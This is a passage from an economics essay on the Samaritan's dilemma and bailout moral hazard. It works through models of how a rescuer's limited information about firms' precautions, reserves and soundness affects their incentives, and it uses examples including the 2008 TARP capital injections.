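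In the example, the firm has such an advantage when the rescuer sees its effort, because it can cut its effort and draw a larger payment. Suppose instead that the rescuer gets an inspection report that is almost always right but could, rarely, show any level of effort whatever the firm had done. If the rescuer is certain that the firm chose an effort of 4.4 and the report shows 2.4, it will conclude that the report is wrong and make its usual payment, which is also 2.4. The firm therefore gains nothing by cutting its effort. An effort of 2.4 isn't stable either, because a rescuer certain of it would pay 3.3 whatever the report showed, and the firm would then raise its effort to 3.8. The only stable effort is 4.4, the same as when the rescuer can't see what the firm does.

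Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's result depends on each side making a definite choice. If players may randomise, his game also has an equilibrium close to the one under full observation when the noise is small. Experimental evidence in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* favours the objection. Experienced players' behaviour did not support Bagwell's prediction in four versions of a similar game with signals of different quality. A government with good but imperfect information may therefore still face the strategic effect.

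The cost of observing may also matter. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the second player must pay even a little to observe the first player's move, both get the payoffs they would get if observation were impossible. This is because a player who is already sure what the other has done will not pay to check.

### Ignorance as a form of commitment

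Not seeing the firm's effort helps the rescuer because it removes the temptation to spend more on a careless firm.

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, made a more general argument about principals, who rely on others' work, and agents, who do that work. If a principal can learn about an agent's performance more easily, it may find it harder to commit to threats, because better information makes its promise not to renegotiate less credible. The agent's incentives may then weaken. Suppose a company threatens to dismiss any branch manager who loses money. If it knows only the branch's results, it may as well carry out the threat. If it also knows that the manager is talented, it will be tempted to forgive the loss, and talented managers will work less hard because they expect this.

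In the rescue example, a rescuer that cannot see the firm's effort still pays, and the firm still expects it to. The rescuer's only credible threat is to refuse extra money for extra carelessness. This lowers its cost from 7.7 to 5.9. If it could bind itself to a fixed payment before the firm chose its effort, it would promise only 1.2, the firm would choose an effort of 5.8, and the rescuer's cost would be 5.5. Not seeing the effort therefore achieves most of the reduction that a binding promise would.

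In *Incomplete Contracts and Privatization* (Schmidt 1995), a government treats a badly run firm more harshly when it knows less about the firm. Suppose a utility produces *y* units of a service worth 20*y* − *y*² to the public. Each unit costs 4 if the manager has found savings and 8 if not. Looking for savings costs the manager 3 and raises the chance of finding them from a quarter to a half.

If the government owns the utility, it knows the cost. It orders the quantity that is best for the public, 8 units when the cost is low and 6 when it is high, and pays the bill either way. The manager gains nothing from finding savings, so he does not look for them. Schmidt calls this a soft budget constraint, meaning a firm's justified belief that someone will cover its losses afterward.

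If the government has sold the utility to the manager, it has to rely on the costs he reports. An owner whose cost is 4 could claim it is 8 and keep the difference of 4 on every unit, so the government must allow him that much profit to get an honest report. It limits the profit by ordering only 4 units, instead of 6, from a firm that reports high costs. A low-cost owner then earns 16 and a high-cost owner earns nothing. Looking for savings raises the owner's expected profit by a quarter of 16, or 4, which is more than the 3 it costs him. The average net benefit to everyone rises from 43 to 45, although a high-cost utility now produces too little.

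In this case, the government cannot see the firm's condition, while the manager's effort is hidden under both public and private ownership. Schmidt (1996), in *The Costs and Benefits of Privatization*, therefore describes privatisation as a way to make a threat to cut subsidies credible. The argument depends on the sale preventing the government from learning the firm's condition. Schmidt assumes that it does because an owner controls the accounts, and acknowledges that a fuller theory would have to explain this.

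The firm must also know that the government cannot see its precautions. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested this with pairs of players who each demanded a share of 100 points and got nothing if their demands totalled more than 100. The second player could choose whether to see the first player's demand before making their own. Looking is a mistake if the first player knows about it, because the first player can then demand 99 and leave the second to accept 1. A second player who is known not to have looked can expect something like an equal split.

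When the first player was told whether the second player had looked, fewer than 40% of second players refused to look at the start, but more than 85% refused towards the end of 15 rounds. When the first player was not told, only 18% refused on average, since a refusal the first player doesn't know about has no effect on what that player demands. People can learn to make this commitment, then, but many do not see its benefit at first. A government that says it will not inspect a firm, but could easily do so during a crisis, is closer to the case where the first player is not told.

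### What a rescuer gives up by not looking

A rescuer bears a higher cost when it cannot see precautions, because it cannot make its help conditional on them. Suppose the rescuer in the example can see effort and can commit to paying 1.1 if effort reaches 16.2 and nothing otherwise. If the firm ignores the offer, its best choice is an effort of 9, for a total cost of 19 including its expected loss. Meeting the threshold also costs it 19, so it is just willing to comply. The chance of failure then falls to 2.8% and the rescuer's cost to 2.9, about half its cost when it cannot see effort.

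As in the Samaritan's dilemma, the rescuer must be able both to commit itself and to see the firm's effort. If the firm chose an effort of 9 and the rescuer were free to reconsider, the rescuer would pay 1.5 to cut its cost from 6.4 to 4.1, so the firm would not believe the threat to refuse. A rescuer that could commit itself but not see effort could do no better than the fixed payment, at a cost of 5.5. Better information about a firm's precautions may therefore do harm when a government cannot commit itself, but a government that can has a good deal to gain from it.

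The threshold that costs the rescuer least makes the firm spend so much on precautions that the total cost is 21.9, well above the total when the rescuer cannot commit at all. A rescuer that also counted the firm's costs could achieve the lowest total by committing to pay 4.5 only if effort reached 4.5.

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, study a similar problem, in which an agent learns early whether a project is likely to succeed. The principal can get an honest warning at no extra cost only if she will not use it to intervene in a way that affects the outcome. Intervention weakens the link between the agent's early effort and the final result, so the agent has less reason to make that effort. The principal would therefore like to commit to letting some projects continue even when she expects them to lose money. She also has to reward agents for reporting bad news, or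 she will not hear it. A rescuer can hardly commit to not intervening, since it wants early warning so that it can act. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, adds that restricting the flow of information can strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it knows.

A threshold creates another problem, because a firm sure of meeting it has no reason to exceed it. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, compare this to an exam. A student who needs 70% can skip part of the course if the exam has many questions, but has to learn all of it to be safe if the exam has only one. When a fixed reward depends on passing a threshold, a principal with less information may get more effort from those who mean to pass.

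The opposite can also happen. Once the principal can see exactly what an agent does, an agent who would otherwise have fallen short may work harder or may give up. The firm in the example is on the verge of giving up. If the rescuer asked for an effort of 17 in return for the same payment, the firm would do better without help, and its effort would drop to 9. To set the threshold well, the rescuer has to know what precautions cost the firm and how much it values survival, as well as what precautions it has taken.

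## Saving as a signal of need

A firm may take more precautions when its rescuer can't see how badly the firm needs them, as long as the rescuer can see the precautions themselves. If the rescuer knows the firm's need, saving only reduces the help the firm gets, but when the rescuer is unsure, saving can also persuade the rescuer that the need is great.

*Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Lagerlöf 2002, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2004) models this with a recipient who saves and a helper who cares about him. The recipient knows how much he will need next year, but the helper does not. He decides how much to save, and she sees his savings before deciding how much to give. If she knew his need, he would save too little, as in the Samaritan's dilemma. Because she doesn't, a recipient in great need has a reason to save more, so that she does not mistake him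 for someone who needs less.

### An exposed firm and a sheltered one

Lagerlöf begins with a rich man and a poor man, each of whom can save or squander. A numerical example with two hypothetical firms illustrates the same idea. In a crisis, the exposed firm is more likely to fail than the sheltered one. Either can build a reserve beforehand at a cost of 15. Survival is worth 100 to the firm, and failure costs other people 100. The rescuer sees whether a firm has a reserve, but not whether it is exposed or sheltered, and then gives it nothing, 10 or 30. The table shows the chance of failure.

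| | No help | Help of 10 | Help of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, no reserve | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Sheltered, no reserve | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Exposed, with reserve | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| Sheltered, with reserve | 15% | 12% | 8% |

Suppose first that the rescuer knows which firm is exposed and which is sheltered. Without a reserve, the exposed firm gets 30 in help and the sheltered firm gets 10. A firm with a reserve gets nothing, because help would cost more than the harm it prevented. The exposed firm's average payoff is then 70 without a reserve and 55 with one, and the sheltered firm's is 80 without a reserve and 70 with one, so neither firm builds a reserve.

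If the rescuer cannot tell the two types of firm apart, there is a separating equilibrium in which only the exposed firm builds a reserve. The rescuer concludes that any firm without a reserve is sheltered, and gives it 10. An exposed firm without a reserve would therefore get 10 instead of 30, and its payoff would be 30. With a reserve its payoff is 55, so it builds one. The rescuer's cost for an exposed firm, including the harm to others, falls from 60 to 30, while the firm is 15 worse off. The sheltered firm still builds no reserve, although one would cut its total cost to everyone from 50 to 45.

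The weaker firm is the prudent one here, just as Lagerlöf's poor man saves while his rich man squanders. Its prudence earns it no help, but it builds a reserve because the rescuer is sceptical of firms without one.

The rescuer may not be this sceptical. If the rescuer thinks the chance that a firm is exposed is at least one in three, there is also a pooling equilibrium in which neither kind of firm builds a reserve and the rescuer gives 30 to both. Lagerlöf's example has a similar second equilibrium, and he does not claim to know which one people would reach.

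### Choosing how much to save

In Lagerlöf's main model, the recipient and the helper each start with the same amount, ω. The recipient saves *s* and spends the rest in the first year. The helper sees *s* and makes a gift, *t*, which cannot be negative. He spends *s* + *t* in the second year, and his payoff is

log(ω − *s*) + β · log(*s* + *t*)

The weight β, which is below 1, measures how much second-year spending matters to him. It can be high (great need) or low. The helper knows both possible values and how likely each is, but not which one is his. Her own payoff is log(ω − *t*) plus α times his, so α measures how much she cares about him. If she knew β, her best gift would be

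*t* = (αβω − *s*) / (1 + αβ)

or nothing if he had saved αβω or more. She gives more when she thinks his need is greater, and less when he has saved more.

Saving is a credible signal of need because the needy recipient values it more. One more unit of saving lowers either type's first-year utility by 1/(ω − *s*) and raises second-year utility by β/(*s* + *t*), which is larger for the needy type because its β is higher. The needy recipient will therefore save that unit in return for a smaller increase in the gift, or despite a larger cut. This is called the single-crossing property.

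Suppose each person starts with 100, α is 1, and β is 0.5 for the less needy recipient and 0.75 for the needy one. If the helper knew β, neither recipient would save anything, and she would give the less needy one 33.3 and the needy one 42.9. If she doesn't know β, the needy recipient can reveal his need by saving 19.2. She then gives him 31.9, so he has 51.1 for the second year. If the less needy recipient copied him, he would also have 51.1 in the second year instead of 33.3, but only 80.8 in the first year instead of 100. He would be no better off with that exchange, whereas the needy recipient is clearly better off making it because his β is higher.

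A separating equilibrium has to meet two conditions:

1. The less needy recipient must not gain by copying the needy one's saving. In the example, this requires the needy recipient to save at least 19.2.
2. The needy recipient must not gain by saving nothing and passing for the less needy one. This requires that he save no more than 33.2.

The less needy recipient saves nothing in any such equilibrium. The helper will recognise him anyway, so he may as well do what he would have done if she had known his need from the start.

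The needy recipient's equilibrium saving can be any amount from 19.2 to 33.2, depending on what the helper would believe about someone who saved a different amount. For him to save 30, for instance, she must suspect that someone who saved 25 might be the less needy type. Lagerlöf calls such suspicions unreasonable, because the less needy recipient would do better by saving nothing than by saving 25, whatever she believed. If the helper has no such suspicions, the needy recipient saves only 19.2. A stronger and widely used version of this reasoning, the intuitive criterion of Cho and Kreps, also rules out every pooling equilibrium in this model, but it rules out no equilibria in the example of the two firms.

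### Too little, enough or too much

Lagerlöf calls an outcome efficient for the needy type if no other outcome compatible with both types' incentives would make the needy recipient or the helper better off without making the other worse off. In equilibrium, this means that the recipient could not do better by saving a different amount, given the gift, and the helper could not do better with a different gift, given the recipient's saving. No separating equilibrium is efficient for both types, because the less needy recipient still saves too little.

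The result covers values of α between roughly one third and 1/(1 − β) for the less needy type, the range in which both types would save too little under complete information. In this range, the needy recipient saves the efficient amount if α is below a lower cutoff, too little if α is between that cutoff and a higher one, and too much if α is above the higher one. Lagerlöf proves that the higher cutoff is always above 1, so oversaving requires a helper who cares more about the recipient than about herself. His computer plots suggest, but do not prove, that the region below the lower cutoff always exists. With β at 0.5 or 0.75, the cutoffs are about 0.41 and 1.55.

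| α | Saving if need is known | Saving as a signal | Efficient saving | Gift after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 19.2 | 27.3 | 31.9 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 15.1 | 12.1 | 52.5 |

When α is 0.4, a needy recipient could prove his need by saving 23.5, but the gift would then be only 5. He is better off saving 42.9 and providing for himself. The helper cannot take money from him, so once the gift reaches zero, saving more does not reduce it, and the recipient saves the amount that is best for him.

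When α is 1, the saver stops at 19.2 because saving another unit would cut the gift by 57 cents, and at that point he would accept a cut of at most 16 cents. When α is 1.9, the helper is so generous that the saver has little need of savings, but he must still save 15.1 to be believed.

### How much doubt is needed?

None of these amounts depends on the probability that the recipient is needy. In the example with α at 1, he saves 19.2 whether the helper thinks there is a 50% or a 99.9% chance that he is needy. But if she is completely certain, he saves nothing.

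This was the main result of an early version of the paper, which appeared in Lagerlöf's dissertation, *Essays on Political Economy, Information, and Welfare* (1997), with a subtitle stating that the dilemma "(almost) vanishes". If the recipient is almost certainly needy and saves the efficient amount, the outcome is efficient almost every time. Lagerlöf proves there that this can happen when the less needy type cares very little about the second year. It can also happen in other cases, such as the example with α at 1, where the efficient saving of 27.3 lies between 19.2 and 33.2.

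But the saving of 27.3 depends on the suspicions that Lagerlöf later called unreasonable. The dissertation acknowledges that stricter rules about beliefs would usually remove near-efficiency, leaving only the weaker result that the recipient saves something. It also gives two reasons to doubt such rules: the simple argument against these suspicions would not work with more than two types, and the rules assume that people can count on their equilibrium payoffs even when the equilibrium itself is in question. By 2002 the near-efficiency claim appeared only in a footnote. The claim is most secure when α is below the lower cutoff, because the needy recipient then saves the efficient amount even without these suspicions.

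The effect also requires the helper to believe that the recipient is probably needy. If the helper is almost sure that the recipient is *not* needy, a small chance that he is changes little, because the usual recipient still saves nothing. A government that wanted to benefit from this effect would have to believe that most firms were exposed and suspect that a few were not. In the example of the two firms, a government with those beliefs might simply give 30 to everyone.

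### Would firms behave this way?

The first requirement is that a needier firm values reserves more. The evidence for this depends on the kind of need. Fahlenbrach, Rageth and Stulz (2020), in *How Valuable Is Financial Flexibility when Revenue Stops?*, found that firms more exposed to the COVID-19 shock benefited more from holding cash. Bolton, Chen and Wang, in *Debt, Taxes, and Liquidity*, note that an extra unit of cash can be worth much more to a financially constrained firm when it has little cash.

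Faulkender and Wang (2006), in *Corporate Financial Policy and the Value of Cash*, found that an extra dollar of cash was worth less to shareholders in more indebted firms. *The Marginal Value of Cash*, which argues that earlier methods gave implausibly high or low estimates, finds that the value first rises with debt and then falls. A likely reason for the fall is that cash in a firm close to default mostly protects its creditors. A firm that expects a bad year may therefore save to show its need, but one already deep in debt probably won't.

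Need can also make saving more expensive. In Lagerlöf's model, both types start with the same income, but in practice a weak firm may have to borrow at a high rate to build a reserve. If the reserve cost the exposed firm more than 40 instead of 15, it would rather pass for a sheltered firm, and the signal would disappear. If only sound firms can afford reserves, a large reserve signals strength, which gives a firm hoping for help another reason not to build one.

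The hidden fact must also affect how much the rescuer wants to give. Lagerlöf's helper cares about β because she cares about the recipient's well-being. A firm might save more because its owners place a high value on its survival, but a government concerned only with the harm to others would not give the firm more for that reason. If the hidden fact is instead the recipient's first-year income, saving signals nothing in Lagerlöf's model, because that income does not affect how much the helper wants to give. If two people care about each other and each is unsure how much the other cares, Lagerlöf expects both to save even less, since each wants to seem less generous.

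The signal also requires the rescuer to observe the firm's reserves but not its need. This is plausible before a crisis, because accounts usually show a firm's cash, while its exposure to a future shock is harder to judge. During a crisis, inspectors may learn how exposed the firm is before the government decides. A firm that expects this has no reason to signal through its savings, so the original dilemma returns. If the rescuer could observe need but not reserves, the strategic effect would disappear. In the example with α at 1, the recipient would save the efficient 27.3 if the helper knew he was needy but could not see his savings.

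A government may also treat reserves as a reason to refuse help. In April 2020 the US Small Business Administration told firms to consider their other sources of cash before certifying that they needed a pandemic loan. In guidance quoted by the law firm Pillsbury, the agency said that a public company with substantial market value and access to capital markets was unlikely to be able to certify this in good faith. Another law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, described the guidance as an apparent response to criticism of loans to such companies.

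The exposed firm in the example builds a reserve even though it then gets no help, so refusing firms that have reserves does not by itself destroy the signal. The signal fails if the government also takes an empty account as proof of need, because an exposed firm without a reserve can then count on 30 and has no reason to save.

A government that can commit to a rescue policy does not have to infer need from saving. In the model in *Crisis Resolution and Bank Liquidity* (Acharya, Shin and Yorulmazer, 2009), banks hold more liquid assets if support for surviving banks depends on how much of these assets they hold. They hold less if surviving banks receive unconditional support or if failed banks receive support.

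Reserves do not stop a firm from choosing a risky business, but in the example that choice is less attractive when the rescuer cannot see how exposed the firm is. Being exposed rather than sheltered costs a firm 10 when the rescuer can see the difference and 25 in the separating equilibrium, so a risky strategy would have to earn more to be worth adopting.

A firm also wants to look sound to lenders. *Bailout Stigma* (2020) studies firms that worry about what accepting public help reveals to the market. Refusing help can then signal that a firm is sound. If lenders took a large reserve as a sign of trouble ahead and charged more for credit, that would add to the cost of the exposed firm's signal. In the example, an extra cost of 25 would be enough to cancel the benefit.

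## Refusing a rescue as a signal of strength

A sound firm may turn down public money that would make it safer, because lenders and customers may conclude from the refusal that it doesn't need help. The sound firm in Baris's second model refuses help to convince the market of its strength, unlike Lagerlöf's needy recipient, who saves to convince the helper of his need. An offer of rescue can then give firms a reason to become sound, which works against the moral hazard it also creates.

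### Four ways to answer an offer

Firms are either sound or weak, and neither the government nor the market can tell which. Baris sets out the moves in this order:

1. The government offers a payment, *b*.
2. Each firm accepts or refuses, and the market sees its answer.
3. The market judges from the answer whether the firm is sound.
4. The firm fails or survives. If it fails, it gets nothing and other people lose *c*. If it survives, its payoff depends both on its condition and on what the market believes about it.

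A good reputation brings a firm cheaper credit and more customers. As in Baris's first model, the rescue payment helps a firm only by making failure less likely, and it reduces a weak firm's risk more than a sound firm's.

Suppose a firm's chance of failure is *a*/(1 + *b*), a form Baris also uses, where *a* is 0.2 for a sound firm and 0.6 for a weak one. The table gives invented payoffs for a firm that survives.

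| | Market thinks it sound | Market thinks it average | Market thinks it weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound firm | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Weak firm | 7 | 6 | 5 |

One of the four possible outcomes is that both kinds of firm refuse, which they do if the government offers nothing. Another is that only sound firms accept, but this cannot last because a weak firm that accepted too would gain both the money and a better reputation.

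If both kinds accept, the market learns nothing from their answers and treats every firm as average. Baris assumes that the market would take a lone refuser for a sound firm, so a sound firm accepts only if the money is worth more to it than being seen as sound rather than average. This can happen, for example, when *c* is 10 and half of the firms are sound. The government's best offer is then 1, and a sound firm gets 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 by accepting and 0.8 × 10 = 8 by refusing, so it accepts.

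In the remaining outcome, weak firms accept and sound firms refuse. Whether a firm accepts depends on two ratios:

- *G* is its chance of survival with help divided by its chance without help.
- *R* is its payoff when the market thinks it sound divided by its payoff when the market thinks it weak.

Sound firms refuse if *G* < *R* for them, and weak firms accept if *G* > *R* for them. Baris's inequality 18, the condition for weak firms, is printed with its sign reversed, which would mean that weak firms accept only when accepting leaves them worse off. His later list of assumptions has the correct sign.

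Since only weak firms will take the money, the government sets the offer to suit them. As in Baris's first model, it raises the offer until another unit would not be worth its cost, which in the example means (1 + *b*)² = 0.6*c*. When *c* is 10, it offers about 1.45, and a weak firm's chance of failure falls from 60% to 24%. *G* is then 1.15 for a sound firm, below its *R* of 1.25, so it refuses. For a weak firm, *G* is 1.89, above its *R* of 1.4, so it accepts. With half of the firms sound, it is also possible that every firm accepts, and the model does not determine which outcome will occur.

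When *c* is below about 3.1, the government's offer is too small to separate the firms. A weak firm would rather refuse, pass for a sound one and accept the risk. Baris does not consider a government that raises its offer to prevent this. In the example, offering slightly more than 0.36 would persuade weak firms to accept, and this would be worthwhile for the government as long as *c* was above about 2.3.

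### Choosing to become sound

Baris then lets firms choose whether to make an effort beforehand. Firms that make the effort become sound, and the rest become weak. Effort costs some firms more than others, and outsiders see neither the cost nor the choice. Baris asks how high a cost a firm will bear to become sound.

Without an offer, a sound firm cannot show that it is sound, and the market treats every firm as average. Being sound is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 and being weak is worth 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so a firm makes the effort if it costs less than the difference, 4.8.

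With an offer that only weak firms accept, being sound is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Being weak is worth 5 times the chance of surviving with help, which is 3.8 when *c* is 10 and 2.8 when *c* is 3.2. The highest cost a firm will bear to be sound is the difference between the two values, about 4.2 when *c* is 10 and 5.2 when *c* is 3.2. The offer reduces care when *c* is 10 and increases it when *c* is 3.2.

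| External cost of failure, *c* | Offer | Weak firm's chance of failure after accepting | Highest effort cost a firm will bear (4.8 with no offer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.39 | 43% | 5.2 |
| 4.6 | 0.66 | 36% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 24% | 4.2 |
| 100 | 6.75 | 8% | 3.4 |

The rescue offer has two opposite effects on the incentive to be careful. It lets the market tell sound firms from weak ones, which raises a sound firm's payoff by 1 in the 80% of cases where it survives and lowers a weak firm's payoff by 1 in the 40% of cases where it would have survived without help. This makes being sound worth 1.2 more, relative to being weak. But the rescue money also makes weakness less dangerous, which is worth 0.8 to a weak firm when *c* is 3.2 and 1.8 when *c* is 10.

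The reputational effect does not depend on *c*, but the offer grows with *c*. The chance to refuse a rescue therefore encourages care least when failure is most harmful. In the example, the offer increases care only when *c* is between about 3.1 and 4.6.

Baris draws the same conclusion from his inequality 26, but the formula has an error. In the notation of the example, it gives a weak firm's chance of failure after accepting as 1/*c*, when it should be (1 + *b*)/*c*. Without the factor of 1 + *b*, the highest effort cost at a *c* of 3.2 would be 4.6 instead of 5.2, and the offer would seem to reduce care. The threshold falls as *c* rises in either version, so his general point still holds.

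An offer that reduces care may still be worth making. When *c* is 10, firms whose effort costs between 4.2 and 4.8 become weak because of the offer. Each then costs the government 3.9 in money and expected harm, compared with 2 if it had stayed sound. Firms whose effort costs more than 4.8 are weak either way, and the offer cuts the cost of each from 6 to 3.9. Baris writes that the government is worse off in this second case because the firm takes the money, but this contradicts his own model, where the government picks the offer that costs it least when a weak firm accepts, and could have offered nothing. The government gains overall if the second group is at least nine-tenths the size of the first.

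Baris holds fixed the payoff of a firm that the market considers average. This is a weaker point in the model, because that payoff should depend on how many firms are sound. If nearly all were sound, the market would treat an average firm almost as a sound one, and firms would bear an effort cost of up to 5.2 without an offer. An offer could not raise that figure, because weak firms accept only if they do at least as well as by refusing and passing for sound. If nearly all firms were weak, the figure without an offer would be 4.4, and an offer would increase care for any *c* between about 3.1 and 7.7. Refusing help therefore encourages care most in an industry that the market already distrusts.

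Refusing a rescue also signals strength only if sound firms have no better way to prove they are sound. If they could prove it by repaying a loan early, for example, refusing the offer would add little to their reputations. Baris expects refusal to matter more for banks than for manufacturers, whose assets are easier to value, and more for listed companies than for private ones, but he does not test this.

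### Stigma in the market for funds

Ford turned down government loans in December 2008 and could then present itself as the healthiest of Detroit's carmakers. Yeon-Koo Che, Chongwoo Choe and Keeyoung Rhee cite this case in *Bailout Stigma*, which examines how the damage to a firm's reputation from accepting help affects a market over time.

In the model, each firm owns two identical assets, one to sell in each of two periods, and only the firm knows what they are worth. It also has a profitable project in each period, which it can fund only by selling that period's asset. Private buyers pay the average value of the assets on sale. The owners of the best assets refuse to sell at that price, so their projects do not go ahead.

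Suppose there are 100 firms, whose assets are spread evenly in value from 0 to 100, and each project earns a profit of 25. Without a rescue, buyers pay 25 for an asset. A firm whose asset is worth 50 loses 25 on the sale and earns 25 on the project, so it is just willing to sell. The 50 firms with the worst assets therefore invest in each of the two periods, for a total of 100 projects.

Now the government offers to buy assets for 65, in the first period only, and everyone can see who accepts. The 50 firms with the worst assets still sell in both periods. Firms with assets worth between 50 and 90 sell once, and the better ones among them refuse the government's offer and sell in the second period. Private buyers then pay 65 to firms that refused and only 25 to firms that accepted. The total rises to 140 projects, although some of the increase comes in the second period. Che, Choe and Rhee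 conclude that a poor initial response to a rescue offer does not necessarily mean it has failed.

A less generous offer can reduce second-period investment below what it would have been without intervention. If the government pays 50, one possible result is that 75 firms invest in the first period, but the best of those that accepted its offer then stay out of the market because buyers would now pay them too little. Their absence lowers buyers' opinion of the other firms, so prices fall below 25 and fewer than 50 firms invest in the second period. Total investment over both periods is still higher than without intervention. In this example, an offer above about 60 rules out this result.

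Secrecy would remove the stigma completely. *Bailout Stigma* finds that a single secret offer does at least as well as any other policy, including a menu of different offers, but that secrecy is hard to keep. For example, in August 2007 the *Financial Times* reported that Deutsche Bank had borrowed from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility the day before. In Monash Business School's *Paying over the odds*, Choe suggests a law could keep recipients' names secret for about ten years and then make them public.

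However, the model leaves out moral hazard. Its firms make no effort and take no decisions about risk, so its case for generous and secret offers ignores how these would affect firms' precautions. Baris's model suggests that both generosity and secrecy would weaken those precautions. A larger offer makes weakness less costly, as the table shows. Under secrecy, every firm could take the money and the market would treat all of them as average. An offer that encourages care when firms can refuse it in public would then discourage care. If half of the firms were sound and *c* was 3.2, the government would offer 0.13 and the highest effort cost a firm would bear under secrecy would be 4.6, compared with 4.8 when there is no offer and 5.2 when firms can refuse in public.

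### What a programme costs when joining it is informative

*Optimal Interventions in Markets with Adverse Selection* (Philippon and Skreta, 2011) shows that when lenders can learn from a firm's decision to join a government programme, the government cannot save money by attracting only the best firms, keeping the programme small or closing the private market.

Suppose 300 firms each want to borrow 100 for a project that will bring in 110 on average. Of these, 100 have a 70% chance of repaying, 100 have 80% and 100 have 90%, depending on the state of their existing assets. Each firm knows which group it is in, but lenders do not. Lenders get nothing from a firm that defaults, so if all 300 borrowed, they would have to ask each for 125 to break even. The safest firms would then repay 112.5 on average for a project that brings in 110, so they do not borrow. Without them, lenders have to ask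 for 133, and 100 worthwhile projects do not go ahead.

The safest firms will borrow only if they owe no more than about 122. At 122, the 300 loans lose 667 in total, which the government has to cover. It could lend to all 300 firms itself, or it could lend to only 46 of the weakest, losing about 14.4 on each, which would improve the remaining pool just enough for private lenders to break even at 122. The cost is 667 either way. Closing the private market wouldn't reduce it, because the safest firms still wouldn't agree to owe more than 122.

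The government also cannot design a loan that only the safest firms want. Weaker firms expect to repay less of any loan, so terms that attract the safest firms attract weaker ones even more. According to Philippon and Skreta, the number of firms that join is therefore a poor measure of whether a programme is working. A better measure is the interest rate paid by firms that stay out, which falls as lenders come to think better of them. In their model, the cheapest form of help is a loan or a loan guarantee. Buying shares costs more because the government overpays some of the firms that join.

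These equivalences break down if firms can switch to a riskier project after joining. Philippon and Skreta assume that private lenders can see such a switch and that the government cannot prevent it. A firm that borrows everything from the government at a fixed rate may then take the riskier project, since its interest rate will not rise. They propose that the government lend as little as will work and private lenders provide the rest. The government charges a low rate as long as the private rate stays at the level for safe projects, and threatens to match the private rate if it rises above that level. A firm that took more risk would then pay a higher rate on both loans.

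This lets a government limit risk that it cannot control, but only after firms have joined the programme. The model does not cover how expecting a programme affects the precautions firms take before a crisis.

### Nine banks that could not refuse

In October 2008 the US Treasury tried to stop markets from learning anything about banks from whether they accepted a rescue. Congress had just approved the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program. On 13 October Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine large financial institutions and gave each a one-page agreement to sell shares to the government. Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, protested that his bank had not made the investments that had got its New York rivals into trouble and did not need a bailout, according to a *New York Times* report that Baris quotes. All nine took part. Together they received $125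 billion and held about 75% of the assets of American-owned banks, according to *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), by the programme's special inspector general (SIGTARP).

A joint statement published the next day by the Federal Reserve (2008) called the programme voluntary. Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who worked on it at the Treasury, write in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* that they had no legal power to force a bank to accept. But Paulson's talking points for the meeting, quoted in CNN Money's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009), included a warning that opting out was not "tenable" and that a bank's regulator would require it to take the capital anyway.

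Jester and colleagues write that they wanted healthy banks to join because they feared the crisis would spread from weak banks to stronger ones, and because they did not want to stigmatise any single institution. When Paulson had earlier urged large banks to raise private capital, most had resisted, partly because they thought it would make them look vulnerable. The Treasury therefore made its money cheap enough for a healthy bank to justify taking it. Banks paid a dividend of 5% for the first five years, less than private investors would have charged, and 9% after that. They could also go on paying dividends to their own shareholders. *Bailout Stigma* cites an estimate that the government paid $125 billion for assets worth between $86 billion and $109 billion.

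In Baris's terms, the Treasury imposed the outcome in which everyone accepts, which protects weak firms. In the example with *c* at 10 and half of the firms sound, a weak firm gets 4.2 if everyone has to accept and 3.8 if sound firms can refuse. But firms that expect compulsion have less reason to become sound, just as they do under secrecy. The highest effort cost they will bear is 3.9, compared with 4.2 when sound firms refuse and 4.8 when there is no offer. The nine banks had made their risky investments long before the meeting, so any such effect would have come later, and only if banks expected the same compulsion in another crisis.

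The government also vouched for the banks when Paulson publicly called them "healthy institutions", as quoted in ABC News' *Government Watchdog Says Treasury and Fed Knew Bailed-Out Banks Were Not Healthy*. SIGTARP found that senior officials had serious concerns about the health of some of them. One of the nine, Merrill Lynch, was in severe difficulty, and Bank of America was buying it. After completing the purchase in January 2009, Bank of America needed another $20 billion. SIGTARP advised officials to describe such programmes more carefully, because accuracy makes them more credible. If a government calls weak banks healthy, investors have less reason to believe it the next time, even if the banks are sound.

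Baris offers Kovacevich's protest as an example of a firm that wanted to reject help. The protest was a weak signal, because a bank in trouble could have protested just as loudly and still received the money. Early repayment is harder for a weak bank to imitate. Signature Bank in New York was among the first to repay, returning $120 million, and its chairman said it did not want the stigma. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, one of the nine, called the money a "scarlet letter" and said he was eager to repay it. But some bankers may also have wanted to leave because recipients had to accept limits on executive pay, which *Bailout Stigma* notes made firms reluctant to take part.

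## Bad projects and concealed losses

Firms in the models of saving and of refusing help sometimes take more care because nobody can see their condition, but a hidden condition can also make risk-taking worse. A lender that can't tell good projects from bad ones may fund a bad one and then find it cheaper to finish it than to stop. A firm that has secretly lost its owners' money may take bets that no informed lender would allow.

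### The soft budget constraint

The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the idea of a soft budget constraint around 1980 to describe firms in socialist economies. These firms paid little attention to profit because they were certain that the state would cover their losses.

Most earlier explanations of rescues were political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, offer an economic one. Even a lender that cares only about profit may keep funding a bad project, because the money already spent is gone either way. They treat this continued funding as normal and ask how any lender manages to refuse it.

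Their model has four steps:

1. An entrepreneur asks for a loan. She knows whether her project is quick or slow, but the lender does not.
2. The lender pays for the first stage and cannot get this money back.
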